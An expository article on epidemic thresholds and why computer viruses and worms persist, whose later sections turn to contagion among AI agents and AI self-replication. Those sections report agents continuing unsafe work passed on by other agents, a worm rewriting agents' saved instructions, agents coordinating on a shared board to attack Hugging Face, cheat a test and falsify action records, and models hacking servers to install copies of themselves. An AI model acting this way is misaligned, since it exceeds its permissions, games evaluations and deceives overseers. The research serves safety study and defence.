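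The critical strength is p = 1/2. A hub whose k neighbours have no other links infects each of them at rate λ/k^p, and each infects the hub at the same rate. The reinfection count from the star calculation therefore changes from λ²k to λ²k^(1−2p). When p is below 1/2, this count increases with k, so large enough hubs still sustain the infection. Bartha and colleagues proved that when p is below 1/2, an infection survives for exponential time on random power-law networks at any spreading rate.

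When p is 1/2 or more, the infection dies out on every network if λ is below 1. This can be proved for p = 1/2 by giving each infected node a weight equal to the square root of its degree. A node with k links infects a neighbour with k′ links at rate λ/√(kk′), and each such infection adds a weight of √k′. Each link adds weight at a rate of at most λ/√k, so all k links together add at most λ√k. Recovery removes the node's own weight of √k at rate 1, so the expected total weight shrinks whenever λ is below 1, however the nodes are linked. With a million infected nodes, an average degree of 6 and λ = 0.5, this limits the average extinction time to about 31 times the average duration of an infection.

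If only the larger of the two degrees counts, the rate is λ divided by max(k, k′)^p, and an infection with λ below 1 dies out on every network only if p is at least 1. When p is between 1/2 and 1, the infection can no longer persist for long around hubs. For γ above 3, it dies out quickly at low spreading rates. For γ below 3 − p, it survives for exponential time at any spreading rate, among groups of moderately connected nodes with many links to each other. With p = 0.7, for example, the threshold is zero for γ = 2.2, but the paper leaves open whether there is a threshold for γ between 2.3 and 3.

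The effect of limiting a hub's contacts also depends on whether the hub keeps using the same links. Cardona-Tobón, Ortgiese and colleagues (2024), in *The contact process on dynamical random trees with degree dependence*, studied nodes that use only some of their links at a time. For example, a hub with 10,000 links might use about 100 of them at once. At λ = 0.2, spreading the same activity evenly over all the links would lower the rate along each one a hundredfold, and λ²k would be 0.04, far too low for the hub to sustain the infection. But if the hub keeps using the same 100 links, infection can pass out and back along each of them at the full rate. With only those links counted, λ²k is 0.2² × 100 = 4, which is enough for the hub and its neighbours to keep reinfecting each other.

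Cardona-Tobón and colleagues proved that this difference can decide whether there is a threshold on infinite random trees with power-law degrees. If the chance that a link is in use falls as 1/√(kk′), the threshold is zero when nodes change their active links at a constant rate, but positive when that rate grows at least as fast as the fourth root of a node's degree.

Defenders don't need a map of the network to limit infection in this way, because they can apply the same cap to every machine. But an infected machine can't be relied on to enforce a limit on itself, so the network or the machines that receive the connections must enforce it. The cap must also apply to the kind of contact that spreads the infection. A cap on emails, for example, won't slow a virus that spreads through shared files.

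### Clustering, geography and changing links

Real networks are often clustered, meaning that two neighbours of the same node are likely to be linked to each other. Eguíluz and Klemm, in *Epidemic threshold in structured scale-free networks*, found a finite SIS threshold in scale-free networks with high clustering and correlations between the degrees of neighbours. They concluded that these features protect a network. Clustering can slow an infection partly because more transmissions go to nodes that are already infected.

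Clustering alone is not a reliable defence, however. Adding links can never make an SIS infection less likely to survive, so clustering can protect a network only by using up links that would otherwise lead to new parts of it. Densely linked groups can also sustain an infection, as they seem to in the router map that Goltsev's group analysed. *How communities help epidemics persist* (2026) argues that communities can do the same.

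Geography can keep hubs apart by making most links short, but it does not stop a large hub from sustaining an infection. *The contact process on Scale-Free Percolation* (2025) describes a proof that an infection survives for a long time once it reaches a node with more than about 1/λ² links. *Phase transitions for contact processes on sparse random graphs* (Jahnel, Lüchtrath and Mönch, 2025) constructs networks in which distance restores a threshold for prevalence but not for persistence. Below the threshold, the infected share of the network goes to zero as the network grows, yet the infection survives somewhere for an almost exponentially long time. Defenders who looked only at prevalence could wrongly conclude that it was about to disappear.

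Changing the links in a network can hinder an infection or help it spread. If nodes replace their neighbours quickly, a recovered hub is no longer linked to the nodes it infected. This restores a threshold for γ above 3, but Jacob and colleagues proved that it does not for γ below 3. If links are absent most of the time, the infection may be unable to spread at all. Cardona-Tobón and colleagues cite a model by Linker and Remenik in which links switch on and off, and in some conditions the infection dies out however high its spreading rate. Defenders who want to use this effect have to control both how often links change and how long they last, because rearranging links quickly without reducing their number could also carry the infection to new parts of the network.

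## Whether computer viruses travel on scale-free networks

Hubs can explain why computer viruses persist, and protecting them can help, only if the viruses spread on a network that has hubs. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani inferred that viruses spread on such a network, without measuring it. Many viruses arrive as email attachments, and email travels through the internet, so they reasoned that the connections between people should have essentially the internet's structure. They also took the similar survival curves of all the viruses they studied as evidence for this kind of network. In a footnote, they extended the idea to people who trade floppy disks.

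Neither the Internet's physical layout nor the exponential survival curves of viruses are strong evidence that viruses spread on scale-free networks. An email virus passes through routers without infecting them, and the layout of cables doesn't determine who writes to whom. Infections below the epidemic threshold produce exponential survival curves on any network.

Several networks join computers, and an infection can use only some of them:

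| Network | Nodes | Links | Infections that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routers | Routers | Direct connections | None of those discussed here |
| Autonomous systems | Networks under a single operator, such as an internet provider | Agreements to exchange traffic | None |
| Web | Pages | Hyperlinks | None of those discussed here |
| Email | People and their PCs | Address-book entries or messages | ILoveYou, many macro viruses |
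| Shared disks | PCs | Disks and USB sticks that people carry between them | Form, Stoned, later versions of Conficker |
| Address space | Machines online | Any machine can try any other | Code Red, SQL Slammer, Mirai, Conficker |

### Maps of the internet

The evidence for a scale-free internet began with *On Power-Law Relationships of the Internet Topology* (1999), in which Michalis, Petros and Christos Faloutsos analysed three maps of autonomous systems, the largest with 4,389 nodes, and a 1995 map of about 3,900 routers. Degrees roughly followed power laws, with exponents of about 2.2 for autonomous systems and 2.5 for routers. In *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2008), Costa, Oliveira and colleagues credit this result and similar ones for the web with starting the interest in scale-free networks.

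Willinger, Alderson and Doyle disputed the router result in *Mathematics and the Internet* (2009). Researchers had mapped routers with traceroute, a tool that lists the addresses a packet passes through. A router has several addresses, and traceroute doesn't show which addresses belong to the same router. It also misses equipment that works below the level of internet addresses, so a whole network of switches can look like one router with a huge number of neighbours. Tracing from only a few places can also distort the map. When Lakhina, Byers and colleagues (2003) simulated this on random networks without hubs, the resulting maps seemed to follow a power law.

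Willinger and colleagues' second argument was based on hardware. A router can handle only so much traffic, so it can have a few fast links or many slow ones. The backbone needs fast links, so high-degree routers sit at the edge, where each connects many customers. Losing one would cut off those customers but not the rest of the internet. The criticism applies less to maps of autonomous systems, which come mainly from routing tables, although those maps miss many links too.

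The dispute over whether the number of links per router follows a power law hardly matters for PC viruses. A home PC has one link on the router map, to its provider, so even an exact power law would not show how many other PCs a virus on that machine could reach.

### Email and disks

In *Email Networks and the Spread of Computer Viruses* (2002), Newman, Forrest and Balthrop mapped a network that viruses use to spread. They built it from the address books on a large university's computer system, and it had 16,881 people and 57,029 links. The distribution of the number of address books listing each person fell off roughly exponentially. The distribution of the number of entries in each book fell off more slowly, but it didn't follow a power law either.

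Only about 23% of the links ran both ways. This weakens hubs, because a hub needs its neighbours to reinfect it. It also changes the mean-field calculation, in which a hub matters only if it is both easy to infect and able to infect many others. Someone with a large address book whom nobody lists will rarely catch the virus. If the size of people's address books were unrelated to how many others listed them, hubs would not lower the mean-field threshold.

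*Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* (Ebel, Mielsch and Bornholdt, 2002) found a different structure in email traffic, using 112 days of server logs from Kiel University. The network had about 60,000 addresses, and its degrees followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.8, which means even larger hubs than in the 2001 theory. It was incomplete because the logs covered the university's own accounts far better than outside ones. A virus that collects addresses from stored messages would spread on something like this network, while one that reads the address book would spread on Newman's.

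A virus's code can also limit how many computers a hub infects. Melissa, a macro virus of 1999, mailed itself to only the first 50 entries in an address book. A person with 5,000 contacts therefore sent it to no more entries than a person with 50, although an entry could be a mailing list with many members.

In *Technological Networks and the Spread of Computer Viruses*, Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues (2004) compared four contact networks, based on internet addresses, shared administrator accounts, address books and email traffic. The networks' structures differed so much that protecting the best-connected nodes could not work as a general defence. In the internet-address network, for example, every machine can reach every other, so there are no hubs to protect. Balthrop and colleagues instead recommended throttling, which limits how quickly a machine can contact new ones.

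Nobody seems to have made a comparable map of who exchanged floppy disks. This is the largest gap in the evidence, because Form and the other boot viruses, which include some of the best examples of the original puzzle, depended on those exchanges. A few PCs, such as those in computer labs and repair shops, plausibly handled far more disks than most, but without measurements we can't tell whether the busiest handled ten or ten thousand times as many.

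### Large hubs without a power law

Researchers also disagree about how common scale-free networks are. In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) tested nearly 1,000 networks and found that only 4% met their strictest criteria. A log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the degree follows a bell curve, fitted most networks as well as a power law or better. Social networks were at best weakly scale-free.

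Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2019) replied in *Scale-free networks well done* that nobody should expect real data to follow a pure power law. They required only that the degree distribution come close to a power law at high degrees. Using statistical methods designed for extreme values, they found that scale-free networks are not rare by that standard.

Whether a network is scale-free makes little difference to epidemics. The mean-field threshold depends on the mean squared degree, which can be large in many distributions besides power laws. The table gives thresholds for four distributions, each with an average degree of 6. The log-normal has a standard deviation of 1.5 in the natural logarithm of the degree.

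| Degree distribution | Threshold, million nodes | Threshold, billion nodes |
|---|---|---|
| All nodes equal | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Exponential | 0.083 | 0.083 |
| Power law, γ = 3 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| Log-normal | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The log-normal network would fail any strict test for a power law, yet a weak virus would persist more easily on it than on the Barabási–Albert network, even with a billion nodes. In a log-normal network of a million nodes, the largest hub would have about 2,400 links. An exponential distribution, by contrast, only halves the threshold.

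The short tail of the address-book network's degree distribution is therefore the strongest evidence against the 2001 explanation. Whether the tail of some other network follows an exact power law makes no practical difference to the spread of viruses.

### Worms that try every address

A scanning worm picks internet addresses, usually at random, and tries to break into whatever machine responds. Any vulnerable machine can infect any other, and all have about the same number of links. The oldest epidemic models assume this kind of well-mixed population, and they have a nonzero epidemic threshold.

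Code Red, which attacked Microsoft web servers, infected about 359,000 machines in under 14 hours on 19 July 2001. SQL Slammer attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that the worm reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

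The simple model fits Slammer's spread well. Slammer infected at least 75,000 machines, and there are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so a random probe had about a 1 in 57,000 chance of finding a victim. An average infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second. At that rate, each infected machine would cause about 0.07 new infections per second, and the number of infected machines would double about every 10 seconds.

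The same numbers show how such a worm can survive for years after nearly everyone has patched. R₀ is the number of probes a machine sends while infected, multiplied by the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. If infections last an hour on average, Slammer needs only about 300 vulnerable machines worldwide to keep R₀ above 1. If they last a day, it needs about a dozen, although chance would soon end an outbreak that small. Firewalls that block the worm's traffic raise the number of vulnerable machines needed, but a scanning worm does not need hubs to persist at very low prevalence.

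Code Red also shows that a few neglected machines can restart an epidemic. The worm was programmed to stop spreading on the 20th of each month. *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) reports that some infected machines had the wrong date, so they kept spreading the worm and restarted the epidemic on 1 August.

### Conficker's slow decline

Conficker provides the best record of how a worm disappears. It appeared in November 2008 and exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched the month before. Its first version spread by scanning, which the research centre CAIDA recorded from the first hours. CAIDA monitors a block of unused addresses that makes up about 1/256 of all internet addresses. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, so CAIDA soon detects a machine that probes at random. *Hybrid Epidemics* (2014) uses the records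 from 21 November, the day of the outbreak, to estimate how the worm spread.

A second version of Conficker, released that December, could also spread through USB sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords. These routes mattered because many providers and companies blocked the worm's scanning traffic. In eWeek's *Millions Hit with Windows Worm as Infection Spreads*, a security researcher suggested that people were carrying the worm into company networks on USB sticks, where it then spread from PC to PC. Conficker's contact network therefore combined random scanning, local networks and USB sticks carried by hand, and it doesn't resemble any map of the internet.

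By early 2009 the defenders had largely taken over the web domains through which Conficker received its instructions. Infected machines kept trying to connect to those domains, so the defenders could count them. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed records of these connection attempts from February 2009 to September 2014 for 62 countries. It measured infections by the average number of internet addresses seen per hour, to avoid counting a machine again whenever its address changed.

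Infections rose, levelled off and then declined almost exactly exponentially. They peaked around the end of 2010, long after the patch. Countries where the worm grew faster peaked earlier, which suggests that the worm stopped spreading when it ran out of vulnerable machines. In the median country, the peak hourly count equalled about 0.1% of broadband subscribers, though the true share was higher because many machines are off at any given hour.

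A small pool of vulnerable machines would be a simpler explanation for low prevalence. If only 0.5% of machines are vulnerable, a worm with an R₀ of 5 levels off at 0.4% of all machines, and one with an R₀ of 50 at 0.49%. Prevalence therefore hardly changes with a tenfold difference in infectiousness, which is what White had wanted from a better model. The explanation is less convincing for Form, since far more than 0.5% of PCs in the early 1990s could catch a boot virus.

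Infections declined at a median rate of 0.009 a week, or 37% a year, so half disappeared in about 18 months. They fell by about 23% a year in the slowest countries and by over 50% in the fastest. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned them.

Later figures are patchy and depend heavily on how infections were counted. DomainTools, a security company, reported over 700,000 infected IP addresses nearly seven years after Conficker appeared. But the records that Asghari's group used contained 12 million different addresses for six weeks at the end of 2014, mostly because home connections change addresses often. Trend Micro counted 2.6 million detections in 2012 and still ranked Conficker among the most prevalent malware nine years after it appeared, but a detection may be an attack that antivirus software stopped.

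Some of the most recent counts come from Hong Kong's computer emergency response team. HKCERT (2019) found Conficker at 565 addresses in the first quarter of 2019, and HKCERT's *Hong Kong Security Watch Report 2024 Q1* (2024) lists 203. That is a decline of about 18% a year, half the earlier median rate. At the earlier rate, 56 would have remained. The numbers are small and cover one city, so they can't give a world total, but they show that the worm was still around more than 15 years after its release.

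### Machines that nobody cleans

A worm can last this long without spreading. Suppose a million machines are infected, no new infections occur, and owners clean or replace 37% of those still infected each year. On average, the last infected machine would disappear after about 31 years. So persistence on this timescale isn't evidence that an infection is above its threshold, let alone that the threshold is zero.

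The figure of 0.009 a week is the cleaning rate minus the reinfection rate, so Asghari and colleagues could not separate the two. Some reinfection occurred. The Honeynet Project, a group of security researchers, noted reports of cleaned machines being reinfected with Conficker after a restart, and two North American internet providers told Asghari's group that some customers were reinfected soon after cleaning up. Other customers ignored repeated warnings.

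Owners differed widely. eWeek reported data from the security company Qualys showing that more than half of machines had the patch after about 30 days, but patching then slowed. In many countries Conficker declined more slowly than the use of Windows XP and Vista, so owners of infected machines were slower than most to replace them. Infections peaked about 5.5 times as high in countries with high rates of software piracy as in countries with low rates, after adjusting for technological development and the share of vulnerable Windows versions. People with pirated copies often turned off automatic updates. National campaigns to clean up infected machines had no detectable effect. Meanwhile Jisc (2014), which runs the network British universities use, stopped monitoring for Conficker because it was getting only a handful of alerts a day.

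An infection can also be both rare and persistent when no machine has more links than any other, if some owners take much longer than others to clean their machines. Suppose that each infected machine would infect one other every ten days if all the others were healthy. Most owners clean their machines after five days on average, but 1% take 1,000 days. R₀ is then about 1.5. If all owners were equally careful, an R₀ of 1.5 would mean that a third of machines were infected. Here the equations give a prevalence of only about 1%, because the infection depends on the neglected machines, about half of which are already infected. Prevalence rises to about 1.3% if contact is 10% more frequent and falls to 0.7% if it is 10% less frequent. Prevalence is more sensitive in the Barabási–Albert model, where a 10% increase doubled the prevalence of a virus that had infected one machine in 1,000.

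In this calculation, a neglected machine acts much like a hub, because a long infection gives it as many chances to infect others as a large number of links would. The incident reports and lifetime data from the 1990s can't distinguish the effect of neglect from that of hubs. White and colleagues observed that old antivirus programs could detect all the common viruses, which shows that neglect was widespread, but nobody has shown that the disk network had large enough hubs.

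New vulnerable machines can have a similar effect. Reinstalling Windows from an old disc brings back the old flaws, and in the 1990s a forgotten floppy could reinfect a PC years after its owner had cleaned it. It's hard to say how often this happened, but a more recent botnet (a network of infected machines under an attacker's control) gives some idea of how much it matters.

Mozi infects routers, video recorders and similar devices by scanning for them. In late 2023 someone sent out an update that removed it from infected devices. Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, in *MoZombie*, nevertheless found an average of 12,501 infected devices a day in 2025, close to the numbers reported before the takedown. The average infection lasted about two days and the median only 10 hours, although devices seen distributing the malware more than once did so for nearly nine days on average. Even with the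 longer figure, the infected population must have turned over dozens of times during the ten-month study. Mozi therefore survives by constantly infecting devices rather than by lingering on neglected ones.

It does so without exploiting any flaw newer than 2022. Mohammed and colleagues concluded that the supply of vulnerable devices was stable, either because owners weren't patching them or because new ones kept coming online. In September 2025, the number of infected addresses at one Pakistani internet provider jumped from 4 to 1,014. The researchers ruled out devices changing addresses as the main cause and suspected that people had connected a batch of old devices.

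Mozi also has hubs, but they are in the network that infected devices use to pass on instructions. The devices keep lists of one another, and about 97% of them had at some point listed at least one of 710 long-lived "supernodes". Removing the supernodes could disrupt the attackers' messages but would do little to stop new infections, because each device finds its victims by scanning and can supply the malware itself. Someone who studied only the messaging network might wrongly conclude that Mozi spreads on a scale-free network and try to eradicate it by protecting that network's hubs.

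Other malware lasts because people keep working on it. Police seized the servers of Retadup, a worm that spreads on USB sticks, in 2019, but Kaspersky's *The Retadup USB worm is back to spread CoffeeLoader* (2026) describes it delivering new malware. *23-Year-Old Sality P2P Botnet Disrupted* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Sality had been active for 23 years when an international police operation disrupted its network. Berger and colleagues point out that the SIS model roughly describes this situation too. If a patch permanently protects a machine against one variant but the malware's developers release another, the machine is in effect susceptible again. But the infection then persists because the developers keep releasing variants, and a low threshold only makes their work easier.

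### A lifetime of 14 months

The lifetimes in the Virus Bulletin data fit the 2001 theory less well than they first seem to. On a network as large as the internet, an infection clearly above the epidemic threshold should last far longer than 14 months once established, and an infection clearly below it should disappear much sooner unless machines stay infected for months.

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani attributed the lifetime of viruses to the finite size of the internet. They suggested that a virus's spreading rate could be inferred from its lifetime and the size of the internet, and that viruses might live longer as the internet grew. But in their model, lifetime is extremely sensitive to the spreading rate λ. For a hub with 10,000 links and infections that last two weeks on average, the formula of Cota and colleagues implies that the infection around the hub lasts 14 months if λ is about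 0.0165, four years if it is 0.02, and six centuries if it is 0.03. A whole class of viruses could therefore have lifetimes of about 14 months only if their spreading rates were nearly the same, a coincidence that the zero threshold was supposed to make unnecessary.

The data don't refute the model outright, because the sample excluded every virus still circulating at the end of the 50-month window. Perhaps many viruses would have lasted for centuries, and the sample contains only the shorter-lived ones. But that wouldn't explain why those viruses disappeared when they did.

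Changing conditions are the most likely cause. People install antivirus software, replace their PCs and stop using floppy disks, and a virus that was above its threshold one year is below it the next. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani suggested something similar when they wrote that the timescale of persistence depended more on how people adopted safety measures than on how soon a remedy was available. Conficker shows that such changes can be slow enough. Its median rate of decline corresponds to a characteristic time of about 26 months, nearly twice the 14 months that seemed puzzling. Conficker came a decade later and was unusually persistent because it disabled Windows updates and antivirus programs, but its slow decline makes a lifetime of about a year unsurprising for an ordinary virus.

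### What the 2001 explanation still explains

The theory is most useful for infections that spread by email. Email traffic at Kiel had large hubs, and a virus that used such a network could have persisted at a spreading rate far too low to sustain it in a network where everyone had about the same number of contacts. The theory may also apply to floppy disks, if a few PCs exchanged enormous numbers of them. In both cases it explains how viruses that differed widely in infectiousness could all remain rare without dying out, which the IBM model could not explain.

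The 2001 explanation, that viruses persist because they spread on scale-free networks, was never the only possible one. Differences in how well owners look after their machines explain the same facts and have better evidence behind them. The two probably worked together, since a well-connected machine that nobody cleans spreads more infection than one that is only well connected or only neglected. For scanning worms, the 2001 explanation is wrong about the network. These worms persist because some vulnerable machines always remain, and defenders would gain more from automatic updates, which reach even inattentive owners, than from searching for hubs.

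## Infection passed between AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads text, uses tools such as a web browser, and reads the results. What it reads affects what it does next, so one agent can change another's behaviour through a message, a shared file or a note in shared memory. If the second agent passes on the same text or plan, that text or plan can spread like an infection. This differs from an AI system copying itself to other machines, because only text moves between the agents.

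### What counts as an infection

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Tencent, describes the spread of prohibited actions between AI agents as an epidemic. Each node is an agent session, one run of an agent with its own history of text, so the same model can be infected in one session and healthy in another. A link runs from one session to another if the second takes in text that the first produced. A session is infected if it proposes or carries out a prohibited action and can pass the plan on. It recovers if it stops on its own or if someone resets or isolates it.

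Recovery gives no lasting immunity, so the SIS model fits better than SIR. But a session can also become infected without any contact, because agents occasionally think of a prohibited shortcut themselves. If this happens in one session in 10,000, 30,000 independent sessions have a 95% chance of producing at least one case. An infection that has died out can therefore start again, which cannot happen in the SIS model.

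### How easily agents infect each other

Wu and colleagues cite an early example, *Agent Smith* (2024), in which Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that could process images. An image placed in one agent's memory made that agent ignore its safety rules, and the image spread as agents met in random pairs. Because the pairing was random, the population was well mixed and had no hubs. The number of infected agents could at most double each round, so an infection starting with one agent would need at least 20 rounds to reach a million.

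Wu and colleagues tested whether newer models would continue another agent's unsafe work. A model with weakened safeguards began 20 tasks and proposed a harmful action in each, and then other models took over. Four models carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% when they did ordinary versions of the tasks. One DeepSeek model did so in 40% of cases when asked directly and in 85% when it inherited the work. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will resist infection.

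Each model attempted each task only once per condition, and a result of no harmful actions in 20 tasks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%. The experiment stopped at the first recipient, so it did not show a self-sustaining outbreak. In the simplest version of the Tencent model, R₀ is the number of sessions that receive an infected session's work, multiplied by the chance that each adopts the plan and passes it on. An infection grows when R₀ exceeds 1, so each infected session would have to reach more than 2.5 others on average if that chance were 40%, or just over one if it were 95%. The experiment can't supply a real value for R₀ because it measured harmful actions, not onward transmission.

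In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether an infected agent would pass a worm on to others, using OpenClaw, an open-source agent system with more than 40,000 active copies. They ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, with five language models. In 63% of trials the worm changed the agent's saved instructions, ran a test command after a restart and passed itself on. The rate ranged from 40% to 84% depending on the model. In a separate test of 90 infected agents, all still had the worm after five restarts.

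In further trials, blocking the commands prevented the direct harm but only reduced the share of cases in which agents passed the worm on from 76% to 70%. Running the agent's tools in an isolated container prevented all lasting infection, but none of the 82 public configuration files that the researchers could read had this protection turned on.

Zhang and colleagues then used an SIS model to project how infection would spread among 40,000 agents. Each agent contacts five others per cycle, and people clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. This gives an R₀ of 21 to 32, depending on the language model, and at least 95% of agents end up infected. If people clean half the infected agents each cycle, between 37% and 58% remain infected.

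This projection is based on laboratory success rates, not data from an outbreak. It assumes that every agent is vulnerable and keeps meeting new peers. An agent that kept meeting the same five peers would soon infect them all, so the worm would spread more slowly than an R₀ of 21 suggests. People might also notice the worm's messages, and other traffic might make agents less likely to act on them.

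*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) followed an infection through several generations of simulated agents. Agents infected early each infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and this number fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. The few agents whose work the others read most did most of the spreading. In one run, 20 of the 23 infected agents traced back to a single starting agent.

### The networks that agents form

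The best data on who interacts with whom come from Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026. In *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) studied its first twelve days and linked two agents if one had commented on the other's post. The network had 14,067 agents and 108,512 links, an average of about 15 links per agent. One agent had commented on posts by 3,473 others. The link counts for the busiest agents are too low because Moltbook supplied at most 100 comments per post. Some accounts may have been people posing as agents.

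Other studies found similar inequality. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, also counted replies to comments and found that the top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions. The hubs interacted mainly with agents that had few links. Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *MoltGraph*, covered 30 days and estimated power-law exponents between 1.95 and 2.83, in or close to the range where the theoretical threshold vanishes.

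The number of links per agent depends heavily on what counts as a link. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (2026) reports an average of 4.2 in its sample, close to AgentWorm's five. Price and colleagues also linked every pair of agents that had posted in the same section of the forum. This produced about 32 million links among 10,191 agents, or over 6,000 each, mainly because so many agents had posted in one general section. Most of those links would carry no infection unless agents read nearly everything posted there.

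The direction of links also affects how infection spreads. Only about 1% of the comment links were reciprocated, and none of the top 20 commenters was among the 20 agents who attracted the most comments. If agents read posts but ignore the comments on them, a prolific commenter is easily infected but passes little on. If they also read the comments, a single comment can let infection pass either way between two agents. The forum data record who wrote to whom but not what each agent read.

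Moltbook's hubs may also do little to sustain an infection, because the median account was active for only about two and a half minutes and agents that have left can't reinfect a hub. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) likewise found that the forum had no stable central agents from day to day.

### What hubs would change

Most published models of agent epidemics give all agents the same number of contacts. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) instead multiplies the infection rate by 1 + CV², where CV is the standard deviation of the agents' degrees divided by their mean. This is equivalent to the 2001 threshold formula, because the average degree multiplied by 1 + CV² equals ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩.

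In the Moltbook comment network, the busiest commenter alone raises this factor to at least 4.6. If text passed both ways along every link, the mean-field threshold would be at most 0.014, compared with 0.065 if all agents had the average number of links.

The table shows how hubs would affect AgentWorm's projections. The last column uses the earlier prevalence formula for a power law with γ = 3, with the average number of contacts unchanged.

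| Contacts per cycle | Success rate | Cleaned per cycle | R₀ with equal contacts | Infected, equal contacts | Infected, power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 5% | 32 | 97% | 96% |
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 21 | 95% | 94% |
| 5 | 84% | 50% | 2.4 | 58% | 55% |
| 5 | 40% | 50% | 1.6 | 37% | 40% |
| 1 | 63% | 50% | 0.7 | none | 10% |

As with computer viruses, hubs make little difference when the worm spreads easily. They can even lower prevalence slightly, because most agents then have fewer contacts than average. The last row shows the case in which Zhang and colleagues found that cleaning would eliminate the worm. With hubs, the worm would persist. Assuming that all agents have the same number of contacts is therefore most misleading when it implies that an infection will die out.

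Experiments have not yet tested this at a useful scale. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) tracked a harmless codeword through a star, a chain and a fully linked network, but each had only five agents.

### A shared message board

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they all downloaded software through the same internal repository, and some found they could leave messages there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident for the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models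 and datasets.

Participation in the attack rose quickly after one agent on the board confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. About 20% of the agents were involved before then, and over 90% joined afterwards. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but thought it would help the group cheat on the test.

Contagion was only one cause. About 95% of the agents ran the same model, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, so they had similar reasons to look for a way to cheat. The agent that started the main board didn't know that others had set up a different one a few hours earlier. But specific techniques clearly spread through the board. About 7% of the agents used one of these, a way of falsifying the record of an agent's actions.

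In network terms, the board was a hub with about 1,200 links. It did not recover by itself, because text stays on a board until someone deletes it. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped running early on 12 July. After 13 July, other agents rediscovered the board and adopted a message-signing method that the first group had developed. A technique can therefore outlast the agents that invented it and spread to agents that never had direct contact with them.

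A few agents also acted as hubs. One coordinator sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that it originated. Removing that agent would have disrupted the group's work, but its messages would have stayed on the board.

### Closing the shared source

Defenders can monitor a shared board or shut it down in one place, but agents may be able to replace it. On 6 July, before the attack, OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased an earlier message board. A new group of agents started running on the evening of 7 July, and by the following afternoon some had found another way to exchange messages. Closing a board removes its messages, but agents can start another as long as they can write to the underlying service.

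Defenders also have to know which services connect their agents. Wu and colleagues checked 14 publicly documented set-ups for testing or running agents. In one, two supposedly separate containers could exchange data over a default network, and disconnecting the receiving container blocked the transfer. If one company runs both the agents and the service that connects them, protecting hubs is easier than on the internet because the company can cut the connection itself.

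OpenClaw users install add-ons from a common marketplace. AgentWorm succeeded in 82% of trials when it spread by that route, compared with 51% and 55% by the other two. Checking add-ons before publication would protect many agents at once. Add-ons, tools and shared memories are all hubs, but nobody seems to have measured how many agents use each one.

A shared source can cause widespread harm without contagion. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a market in which 400 trading agents responded to the same fake headline. The agents sold all their shares, and the market crashed in every run. No agent had to infect another, so an epidemic threshold would have offered no protection. Automatic trading halts and loss limits outside the language model prevented the crash.

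Many agents also share a model provider. Using the same model doesn't normally let text pass between two sessions, but it gives them the same weaknesses. A provider that makes its model more resistant can therefore protect many agents at once, without knowing which of them are in contact.

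## AI systems that copy themselves to other machines

A replicating AI spreads by copying the model itself, not just text, to other machines and running it there without human help. Each copy can then look for more machines.

A working copy of an AI system needs the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), a program to run them, and a harness, the software that lets the model use tools and act on the results. In the 2025 RepliBench tests, Black, Stickland and colleagues gave five leading models separate parts of the copying task, such as obtaining computing power and weights. The models managed many of the parts, but the researchers did not consider them a credible threat. In 2026 three groups tried to combine the parts.

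### Copying between servers

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov et al., 2026) reports over 1,000 experiments at the AI safety group Palisade Research. The researchers told a model to break into a second server and install a working copy of itself there. Each target ran a website with a single planted flaw of a common, easily exploited type, and had no other defences. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

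The Qwen models could copy themselves because anyone can download their weights. The weights of Claude and GPT models are secret, so those models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The table shows results for the first target.

| Model | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 13% | 13% |
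| Qwen3.6-27B | 33% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% | 15% |

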